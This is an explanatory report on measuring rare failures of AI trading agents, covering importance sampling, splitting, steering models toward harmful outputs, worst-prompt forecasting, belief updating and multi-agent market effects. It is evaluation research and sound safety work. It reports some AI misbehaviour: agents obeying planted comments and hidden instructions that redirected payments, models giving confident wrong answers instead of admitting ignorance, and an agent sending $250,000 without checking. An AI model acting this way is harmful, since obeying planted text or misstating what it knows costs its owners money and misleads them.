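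Trading agents have no comparable benchmark. Police record serious crashes in a standard form, but nobody keeps a public register of orders that private investors place by mistake. What counts as a trading failure also depends on the limits an owner has set, while a crash counts as one whoever is driving. Putting 30 percent of an account into one share breaks the example agent's rules, but a private investor is free to do it. It is also unclear which unit a failure rate should use. A year of the agent's trading can be measured as 250 days, 1,250 orders or up to $2.5 million in order value, and an agent that splits its orders into smaller ones would look safer per order without being any safer.

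### Importance sampling

Simulation removes the wait, but at the ten cents per run assumed earlier, three million runs cost $300,000, and the tester may have to pay again after every change. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because the tester deliberately makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this.

As before, $p(x)$ is the probability of a disturbance sequence $x$ in use. The tester chooses other odds, $q(x)$, under which failures happen more often. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

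$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\} = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\}.$$

The second sum is an average over runs drawn from $q$. The tester therefore draws $N$ sequences from $q$, gives each failing run the weight $w = p(x)/q(x)$ and each successful run zero, and averages:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\notin\psi\}.$$

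This gives the right answer on average, provided that $q$ allows every failure that can occur under $p$.

In the earlier example, the agent breaks its exposure limit when a quote goes stale (one run in 1,000) and a duplicated retry follows (one in 50 of those). The tester can simulate each event with a probability of one half, so that a quarter of all runs fail. Each failing run then has a weight of

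$$\frac{1/1000}{1/2} \times \frac{1/50}{1/2} = 0.00008,$$

and a quarter of 0.00008 is 0.00002, or one in 50,000, as it should be.

The saving depends on how often runs fail under $q$ and how much their weights differ. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two effects:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{P_{\text{fail}}^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

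Here $r$ is the share of runs that fail under $q$, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly $q$ raises the odds of different failures. $\chi^2$ is zero when all failing runs have the same weight. With $r = 1/4$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, 1,000 runs give a typical error of 5.5 percent of the true rate. Plain counting would need almost 17 million runs for the same precision.

The second term is a problem when the tester does not know all the ways the agent can fail. The example agent can also misread a unit and miss its loss check, which happens in one run in 200,000. If the tester does not raise those odds, most tests of 1,000 runs will not contain this failure, and their estimates will be a fifth too low. Occasionally the failure will appear in a run without a stale quote. That run has a weight of about 2, which alone raises the estimate to one in 500, a hundred times the usual result. The method is still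 correct on average, but an owner who runs one test will probably get an estimate that is too low and may get one that is far too high.

### Why long runs are a problem

Over a run with many steps, the weight is a product of one ratio per step:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

A run's weight is the product of a factor from each step, so small differences compound. Suppose a data feed lags at one step in ten, and the tester raises this to one in five. Each step with a lag then multiplies the weight by 0.5, and each step without one multiplies it by 1.125. Neither factor is extreme, but after many steps a few runs carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of ordinary runs that would be about as informative.

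| Steps per run | Effective size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5,450 |
| 50 | 480 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 200 | Less than 1 |

A tester can avoid much of this by changing the odds only at the steps that matter for the failure. This is feasible for stale quotes but harder when the randomness comes from a language model, which makes a random choice at every token (a word or part of a word). A trading day may involve thousands of tokens, and an unusual choice at any of them could start the failure.

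### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Multilevel splitting leaves the odds alone and divides the path to a failure into stages. Let $L_1, \dots, L_6$ be six levels of danger, each reachable only through the one before, with $L_6$ the failure itself. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_6 \mid L_5).$$

If one run in ten passes from each level to the next, the product is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

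The tester starts 1,000 simulated trading days and stops each one if it reaches the first level, such as coming within $1,500 of the exposure limit. About 100 do. For each stopped run, the tester saves the conversation and the simulated account, makes ten copies, and continues them with fresh random draws. About 100 of these 1,000 copies reach the second level, and the tester repeats the procedure until some runs fail. In the ideal case, the 6,000 partial runs give a typical error of 23 percent. Plain counting would need more than 18 million full runs to reach the same error.

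The ideal case assumes that copies of the same run soon diverge and that danger builds up gradually. The stale-quote failure violates the second assumption, because the first order leaves a margin of $1,250 and the duplicate takes the account straight to −$250. Levels between those values would not help. The tester would do better to use the events as levels, first the stale quote and then the lost reply.

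Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting inside language models to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They measured how close an input came to doing this by how far the token trailed its strongest competitor. The three models had only one, two and four layers, so the estimates could be checked against reference rates. Those rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and came from more than four billion samples for each of eight kinds of input.

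Importance sampling over input texts often found no text that produced the chosen token and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting avoided this problem. Its estimates were centred closer to the true rates than those of the strongest alternative method, but were more scattered. The alternative tended to overestimate how often the rarest events occur, but scored better under a rule that penalised underestimates heavily. The choice of method therefore depends partly on which error would be worse for the tester.

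Weighted-ensemble sampling is related to splitting and works on partly written answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of answers at regular points and group those with similar internal representations in the model. They copy answers from sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. Poor grouping wastes runs but does not bias the result.

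The gains were small. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling when a model with 33 million parameters had a probability of about one in 80,000 of writing a toxic story. Grouping unfinished answers by their toxicity so far was less efficient than plain sampling, presumably because the first few words of a toxic story often look harmless. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method had smaller errors than two rival methods in three categories of harmful request, but those failures were not very rare, occurring in 0.25 to 4 percent of answers.

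The method has an advantage when samples must be reused under a new definition of failure. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after the runs were complete and reused the same samples. Under the widest definition, the estimates from the two competing methods were off by about 60 percent, while those from the better versions of the new method were off by one or two percent. An owner who lowers the maximum acceptable loss from $1,000 to $500 would face the same problem, since a test designed to produce $1,000 losses may contain few between $500 and $1,000.

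### Making a model fail more often

To use importance sampling on a language model's own choices, a tester needs a second model to serve as $q$. The second model should fail often, but in the same ways as the original.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model without retraining. The method averages the original model's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then adds the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model writes. Adding more of this difference produces more harmful answers but moves the model further from the original, so the method searches for the best amount. It can also switch back to the original model after the first part of an answer, which keeps the weights from spreading further.

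Testing a single answer per request is not enough to find rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the rates from brute-force counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. The brute-force figures are imprecise at that level, since 10,000 samples contain about one such failure.

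Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events. They adjusted the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty grew when the importance weights became too uneven. They mostly chose simple events, such as a particular token appearing in a short continuation, so that a tester could calculate an accurate reference probability from the model's own token probabilities without waiting for the event to occur.

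For single tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95 percent of estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. A broker could use estimates this accurate to distinguish a failure that happens once a week from one that happens once a century.

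The gains were smaller when an event required three words, at most 35-fold if the words had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold if any order counted. For the more common combinations, training took more compute than it saved. This limitation matters for trading agents because their serious failures tend to combine several events. The tests also used small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and outputs of at most 50 tokens.

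Reichherzer and colleagues avoid reweighting by extrapolating from a model in which the failure is common. They start with two versions of a model, one before safety training and one after, and exaggerate the difference in reverse:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) + \text{constant}.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the trained model, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the earlier one. Higher values make failures more frequent. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate falls along a nearly straight line as $\alpha$ decreases. If a model fails in 10 percent of runs at $\alpha = 3$ and each step down divides the rate by ten, the trained model four steps below should fail in one run in 100,000. But small errors in the slope compound with each step. If each step actually divides the rate by 13, the estimate is almost three times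 too high.

One batch of 1,024 judged runs is enough to estimate both the failure rate and the slope, because the token probabilities of each failing run show how quickly that run becomes less likely as $\alpha$ falls. Of 41 estimates for versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to about one in 100,000. All the tasks were short pieces of code.

The same runs also allowed a comparison of extrapolation with importance sampling. On one task, the exaggerated model never wrote the faulty programs that the trained model occasionally wrote. There, importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 70, while extrapolation overestimated it by about 30 percent. When the two models failed in the same ways, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and extrapolation once overestimated the rate by a factor of five. A tester cannot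 tell which case applies without a sample of the real failures, but a large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning that at least one is inaccurate.

### Forecasting the worst request

These methods estimate the failure rate for a given prompt, but users write many different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest failure probability among far more prompts than a tester can try. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability $Q$ that it produces the failure, even if none of its answers has failed. They then base the forecast on only the ten highest values of $Q$.

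The highest value grows with the number of prompts, and each tenfold increase tends to shrink $-\ln Q$ by about the same factor. The figures below are invented for the example agent and use a factor of 0.75.

| Customer messages | $-\ln Q$ for the riskiest | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 12.0 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.0 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
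| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

A tester who saw only the first 1,000 messages would probably observe no failure, but could expect a customer to send a much riskier message after release.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of requests could be used to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. The requests sought dangerous chemical and biological information, and the risk was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts from at most 1,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 requests in 72 percent of cases, and were too low in 34 percent. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. The test requests also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users change what they ask, and attackers do so on purpose.

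*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast's usual random error leans towards overestimating the risk, which is the safer direction. But the forecast can be far too low if risk rises faster than the line among the worst prompts, or if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that users will send. In the paper's test on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

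For the example agent, testing on ordinary instructions such as "buy ten shares" would reveal little about how it responds to a stranger's story of a sick uncle. Adding more ordinary instructions would improve the line's fit but would not correct the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In a password game and a simple grid world, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training set must include the rare kinds of input, so someone still has to think of them or find them in logs.

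### From one prompt to a year of trading

None of this language-model work estimates the failure rate of an agent that trades for a day, calls tools and reacts to the results. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They describe a version for longer conversations, but it multiplies weights across every turn and requires a model of how the user would reply.

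These methods also need the model's weights, internal activations or token probabilities. A broker that rents its model from a large developer may not have access to them. The developer could run the tests, but it does not have the broker's tools and customers. The broker can still apply importance sampling and splitting to events that its simulator controls, such as stale quotes and lost replies, because this does not require access to the model's internals. It can then rerun the agent many times for each combination of events. This is probably the most useful approach for trading agents at present, although it will miss rare failures that begin in the model's own choices.

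A failure rate estimated for one prompt also can't be taken as the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, keeping roughly the same meaning. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700. The lower rate is far too small to confirm by counting harmful answers, but repeated sampling did produce them sooner for the riskiest rewordings.

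To get a rate in use, the tester has to average over everything that users send. Suppose 999 customers in 1,000 phrase an instruction in a way that causes a failure once in ten million runs, and the last customer uses a wording that causes one in 1,000. The overall rate is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-7} + 0.001 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The unusual wording accounts for more than 90 percent of failures. A tester who measured only the common wording, even perfectly, would report one-eleventh of the true failure rate. Testers have to use customer records to estimate how often the unusual wording occurs, and that frequency can change after the test, as can the odds of a stale quote or a market crash.

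## When the real environment differs from the tested one

A failure rate measured in testing applies to the test environment. The environment after release can differ from it in four ways, and each needs its own tool.

| What the tester does not know | Example | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | Has the market turned from calm to stressed? | A belief that the agent updates with each observation |
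| The odds | How often do quotes go stale? | The worst case over several plausible models |
| Whether the odds will last | Will next year be as calm as this one? | Error margins that adjust to recent mistakes |
| How the environment will react | Will other agents sell on the same news? | Simulations with many agents |

### Hidden state

An agent sees prices, balances and messages, and has to infer everything else, such as whether other traders are about to sell in a hurry. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of hidden states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and two sets of probabilities. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s',a)$ is the probability of then observing $o$.

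Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief $b$, which gives each state a probability. After each action and observation it calculates a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\,\sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

The sum over $s$ moves the old belief forward in time. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

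Suppose a market is either calm or stressed. A calm market becomes stressed on 2 percent of days, and a stressed one calms down on 10 percent. A certain share moves by more than 2 percent on 5 percent of calm days and on 40 percent of stressed days. After a long quiet spell, the belief in stress settles at about 3 percent. By the next day it is $0.03 \times 0.90 + 0.97 \times 0.02 = 0.0464$. If the share then makes a large move, it becomes

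$$\frac{0.0464 \times 0.40}{0.0464 \times 0.40 + 0.9536 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28.$$

The example agent now considers the option spread from earlier, which earns $100 if the share holds its value and loses at most $400. For simplicity, we assume the spread always earns $100 in a calm market and always loses $400 in a stressed one.

| Day | Share price | Chance of stress | Average result of the spread |
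|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Small move, after a quiet spell | 3% | +$85 |
| Monday | Large move | 28% | −$40 |
| Tuesday | Large move | 74% | −$272 |
| Wednesday | Small move | 57% | −$184 |
| Thursday | Small move | 41% | −$103 |

On Monday and Thursday the market is probably calm. An agent that acts on the most likely state would open the spread on both days and lose money on average, because the chance of stress is above the 20 percent at which the spread breaks even. A safety requirement can be stricter than breaking even. If the owner accepts at most a 5 percent chance of the $400 loss, the agent may trade only on Friday.

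Lobstar Wilde made this mistake with its wallet. If it had allowed even a 1 percent chance that its balance came from something other than the purchase it had just made, the expected loss from sending tokens worth $250,000 would have been $2,500. Looking up its past transactions would have cost almost nothing. In a POMDP, looking something up is an action like any other, and it is worth taking when the answer could change the decision. ACAS X, the aircraft system described earlier, handles noisy sensors similarly, weighing the penalty for each instruction over all the positions where the other aircraft might be.

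Language-model agents usually keep no numerical belief. A tester can have ordinary code calculate one and pass it to the model, or ask the model for a probability and compare it with the true state recorded by the simulator. But the code's calculation depends on odds that somebody has to supply. If large moves occur on 20 percent of stressed days instead of 40, the same calculation puts Monday's chance of stress at 16 percent, and the spread looks profitable.

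### Unknown odds

When several descriptions of the environment fit the evidence, the tester can put them in a set $\mathcal{M}$ and report the highest failure probability among them:

$$P_{\text{worst}} = \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} P_m(\text{fail}).$$

The earlier figure of one stale-quote failure in 50,000 runs is based on assumed rates of one in 1,000 for stale quotes and one in 50 for retries. If the broker's logs are consistent with stale-quote rates from one in 2,000 to one in 200 and retry rates from one in 100 to one in 20, the failure rate lies between one in 200,000 and one in 4,000.

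The worst case covers only the models the tester thought to include. A single broker outage could freeze quotes and lose replies at the same time. If half of all stale quotes come with a duplicated retry, the worst case rises to one in 400.

A more general bound needs no list of models. Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories in the test and $Q$ their distribution in real use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event:

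$$d = \max_A \,|P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Failure is one such event, so $Q(\text{fail}) \le P(\text{fail}) + d$. If the tester estimates one failure in 10,000 runs and the distance is 0.01, the real rate could be as high as

$$0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101,$$

or about one in 100. The bound has to allow for the possibility that one real run in 100 is of a kind the simulator never produces, and that all of those runs fail. For an agent whose runs last a trading day, that means two or three strange days a year. Even a tested rate of zero would leave the bound at one in 100.

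A distance of 0.01 is also quite small for a simulated market. If the simulator's odds are off by 0.0001 in each minute of a 390-minute trading day, the distance for the whole day can reach almost 0.04. By the rule of three, a tester needs more than a year of real trading, about 300 days without a strange one, to show that strange days make up less than 1 percent.

Critics can fairly call a published failure rate of "one in 10,000" false precision on these grounds. The usual reply is that the bound is too pessimistic because it assigns all the missing probability to failures. If the tester can argue that no failing trajectory is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in the test, the real failure rate is at most $k$ times the tested one. With $k = 10$, a tested rate of one in 10,000 gives a real rate of at most one in 1,000.

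Ratio bounds also make it possible to compare versions of an agent. Suppose the simulator's probability for every failing trajectory is within a factor of five of the real one. A version that failed in one simulated run in 1,000 then fails in at least one real run in 5,000, while a version that failed in one in 100,000 fails in at most one in 20,000. The second version is safer, even though neither real rate is known. In general, if the probabilities are within a factor of $k$, the ranking is certain when the simulated failure rates differ by more than a factor of $k^2$. But no value of $k$ can account for a real failure that has zero probability in the simulator.

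A tester can also compare two versions without estimating how likely each scenario is, by running both through the same fixed set of stress scenarios, such as the 2020 crash, a frozen price feed and a trading halt. If the new version passes every scenario the old one passes, and others too, it is better on that set regardless of how often each scenario occurs. An average score, by contrast, depends on how many scenarios of each type the tester included.

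When the real environment differs from the tested one, test results don't reliably predict absolute failure rates, but they can still show which of two prompts or models to prefer. For a release decision, a range with its assumptions stated reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. A hard limit on the possible loss also helps because it holds whichever model of the environment is right.

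### Change over time

Odds that were right last year can become wrong. Conformal prediction puts an error margin around a forecast based on its past errors. Robotics researchers use it to draw a zone around a pedestrian's predicted position. For the example agent, the forecast could be that a share's price tomorrow will be the same as today, so each error is the size of that day's price move.

The tester ranks the last 99 forecast errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 2.1 percent. If all 100 errors, including tomorrow's, are equally likely to come in any order, there is at least a 90 percent chance that tomorrow's error will be no larger than 2.1 percent, because it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. This argument works for any forecast, good or bad, and for any distribution of errors.

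The 90 percent guarantee requires every ordering of the days to be equally likely, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Markets violate it because large moves tend to cluster. The guarantee is also an average over all days, so a margin can meet it and still fail on nearly every day of a crisis if crises are rare enough.

The adaptive version, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin after each outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses that the tester accepts, here 10 percent, and $\alpha_t$ the working value on day $t$. The update rule is

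$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\gamma = 0.02$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.018, which widens the next margin, and a hit raises it by 0.002. The two balance when one day in ten is a miss.

Over a long enough period, this keeps the miss rate near 10 percent even if the market changes, without assuming exchangeability. After $T$ days, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most $(0.9 + \gamma)/(\gamma T)$. This bound is 18 percentage points after a year of trading and still almost two points after ten years.

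The margin adjusts slowly to a sudden market break. Suppose daily moves follow a bell curve and triple in size overnight. The 2.1 percent margin, which used to miss one day in ten, now misses almost six in ten. It would have to be 6.3 percent to cover 90 percent of days again, but it widens only to about 2.2 percent after the first miss. If the calculation still draws on errors from the quiet period, $\alpha_t$ takes about 12 trading days to reach zero, when the margin becomes infinite and therefore useless. Adding the newest errors to the calculation shortens the delay, and so does a larger $\gamma$, although a large $\gamma$ makes the margin fluctuate widely in ordinary times.

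Adaptive margins suit gradual drift. If conditions change abruptly, an agent that already holds a dangerous position will lose money before the margin adjusts, so protection has to come from limiting the size of its positions beforehand.

### What an unsure agent can do

An agent that recognises its uncertainty can trade smaller amounts. Suppose the owner accepts a $40 loss on a purchase if the price falls to the edge of the margin. With a margin of 2.1 percent, the agent may buy about $1,900 of the share, and with a margin of 6.3 percent, about $630.

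The agent can also wait for more information, which is safe only if none of its current holdings become riskier in the meantime. In the two-state market, the chance of stress fell from 74 to 41 percent after two quiet days, so an agent that needs it to fall to 5 percent would have to wait considerably longer.

Asking the user helps when the user knows the missing fact, such as whether "drops ten percent" means from the peak or from the purchase price. It does not help when a price quote is stale, because the user probably knows less about the quote than the agent does.

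The agent should ask its owner before acting when the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of asking. If a question takes $2 worth of the owner's attention and a wrong order costs $40, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 5 percent. For an irreversible $2,000 transfer, the threshold is 0.1 percent. If the owner cannot answer, the agent should refuse. Testers have to count needless questions and refusals as well as bad orders, because counting only bad orders would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything.

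All of this assumes that the model can detect when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this for factual questions in fields such as business, law and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that responded "I don't know" to all of those questions would score zero.

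An owner who picks the most knowledgeable model may get one that often gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In the autumn of 2026, models differed widely in how often they did this. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon to 11 percent. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 also combined high accuracy with many wrong answers. It got 68 percent of questions right, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it answered about 22 percent of questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it could not answer. Carbon had the top net score, 54, although its accuracy works out at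 only about 59 percent.

The rate can fall quickly between models. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the later figure of 59 percent does not show that the rate rose again.

Trading agents can look up most facts, so testing their recall is only indirectly relevant. Testing whether they notice when they need to look something up is more relevant. A tester can omit a fact from what the simulated broker reports, such as whether a quoted loss is per share or per contract, and count how often the agent guesses.

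### Agents in altered environments

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to agents that complete computer tasks by typing commands when something they take for granted stops being true. A model analyzed successful runs, listed the assumptions behind them, and changed the environment so that one assumption no longer held. For example, a folder where the agent had saved its results would no longer accept files. The instruction and the grading stayed the same. The researchers kept an altered task only if the old solution failed and GPT-5.5 solved the new version at least once.

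On the main set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 percent in the original environment to 53.4 percent in the altered one. A model's success rate in the first poorly predicted its rate in the second. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5 to 61.9 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4 to 74.2 percent.

Weaker agents mostly noticed that something had changed, but they were more likely than stronger ones to repeat what had just failed. According to a model judge, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 77.5 percent of runs, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1 percent. When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instruction, without advice on how to handle it, the models recovered 72 percent of the lost performance on average. Brokers could take the same simple step by telling agents when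 the order tool changes.

Training also improved a small model's success rate in altered environments. Training on unaltered tasks raised it only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent, while training that included altered tasks raised it to between 27.6 and 29.5 percent.

The study covers only single changes in short tasks, and it scores only completion, so a sensible decision to stop counts as a failure. But the method transfers well to trading agents. A tester can take a clean trading day, list the assumptions the agent relied on, and break them one by one. For instance, if the balance tool starts to report cents instead of dollars, an agent that doesn't notice will treat a $20,000 balance as $2 million.

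### An environment that reacts

Every order moves the price a little. A common rule of thumb estimates the move as $\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$, where $\sigma$ is the share's typical daily move, $Q$ is the value of the order and $V$ is the value traded on a normal day. For a share that typically moves 2 percent a day and has $1 billion of daily trading, a $2,000 order shifts the price by about 0.003 percent, which the tester can ignore. If 100,000 copies of the example agent place the same order, they trade $200 million and shift the price by about 0.9 percent.

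A backtest misses the effect of the agent's own orders on prices, but agent-based simulators can include it because they generate prices from the orders of many simulated traders. ABIDES, which Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in 2019, models an exchange message by message. It delivers each order and price update after a realistic delay, and thousands of simulated traders respond to what they receive. A tester can simulate the same trading day twice with the same random seeds, once with the agent's orders and once without, and compare the prices.

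The designer of a market simulation has to decide how the other traders behave, and very different populations of traders can produce equally plausible prices. *Agentic Trading* describes such simulations as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, and notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents affect a market.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows why the market's reaction to an agent's trades matters. A US fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The futures lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes, then recovered after the exchange paused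 trading for five seconds. How much the program contributed to the crash is still disputed. But replaying it on recorded data could not have revealed this feedback loop, because the recorded volume stays the same however much the program sells.

### Agents that think alike

Mistakes by many independent traders largely cancel out, and shared mistakes do not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between price and fair value, and a remainder. If the remainders of $N$ agents have variance $\sigma_r^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

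$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_r^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma_r^2.$$

The first term shrinks as agents join the market. The second remains however many there are.

To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for a crowd of any size, so a million such agents would reduce variance about as much as two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

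The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A broker that offers customers a choice of models may therefore get less variety than it expects. The evidence for the capability effect is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

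Agreement among agents is useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset in which the price changes each round by $\delta \cdot \text{net}/N$, where $\text{net}$ is shares bought minus shares sold and $\delta$ is large in a thin market. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as more language-model agents replaced random traders.

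Then the researchers gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language-model agents, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value only 42 percent of the time. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily agents obey planted text. But agents that read the open web will encounter such text, and one false story can reach all of them in the same minute.

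*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models trading with one another in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices, settled on the competitive price less reliably than people do. This is compatible with the first result of Ross and colleagues, who told their agents the approximate fair value and compared them with random traders. Boston 25 News reports that lawmakers raised the risk of herding among agents trained on similar data in a June 2026 letter to the SEC, the US markets regulator.

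### A market of shopping agents

Shopping agents can also change the market they shop in. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. It scored well if it bought everything the customer wanted at a low price.

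When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 lowered the customers' total benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

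This is probably because the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold. The order of the search results hardly affected the stronger models' choices, so testing that order alone would not have revealed the problem in those models.

The models also differed in how well they resisted manipulation by businesses that put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may wait for a second offer. The simulated businesses also did not learn. Real ones would soon find that replying fast earns more than offering a better price, and the bias toward first offers would then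 cost customers more than the experiment measured.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Suppose 100,000 copies of the example agent each hold $2,000 of the same share, and each has a sensible rule to sell after a fall. The copies are split into four equal groups, which sell when the price is down 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent. Each group's sales push the price down by another 2.5 percentage points. Bad news then takes the price down 2 percent. The first group sells, and the fall reaches 4.5 percent. That triggers the second group, whose sales take the fall to 7 percent. This triggers the third group, which takes it to 9.5 percent, and then the last, which takes it to 12 percent.

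If sales by each quarter of the agents moved the price by only 1.5 points, the fall would stop at 3.5 percent, because the second quarter of the agents would never sell. A modest rise in the number of agents, or a modest drop in other trading, can therefore make a harmless rule cause a crash. Testing a single copy would not reveal the difference, because it correctly sells $2,000 of a falling share in both cases.

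A test of one agent treats $p(x)$, the probability of each disturbance $x$, as fixed. Releasing the agent to many customers changes those probabilities, because each copy's orders become disturbances for the others.

Self-driving cars have had the same problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as designed, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. This is a sensible precaution for a single car, but so many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and cars blocked the streets while they waited.

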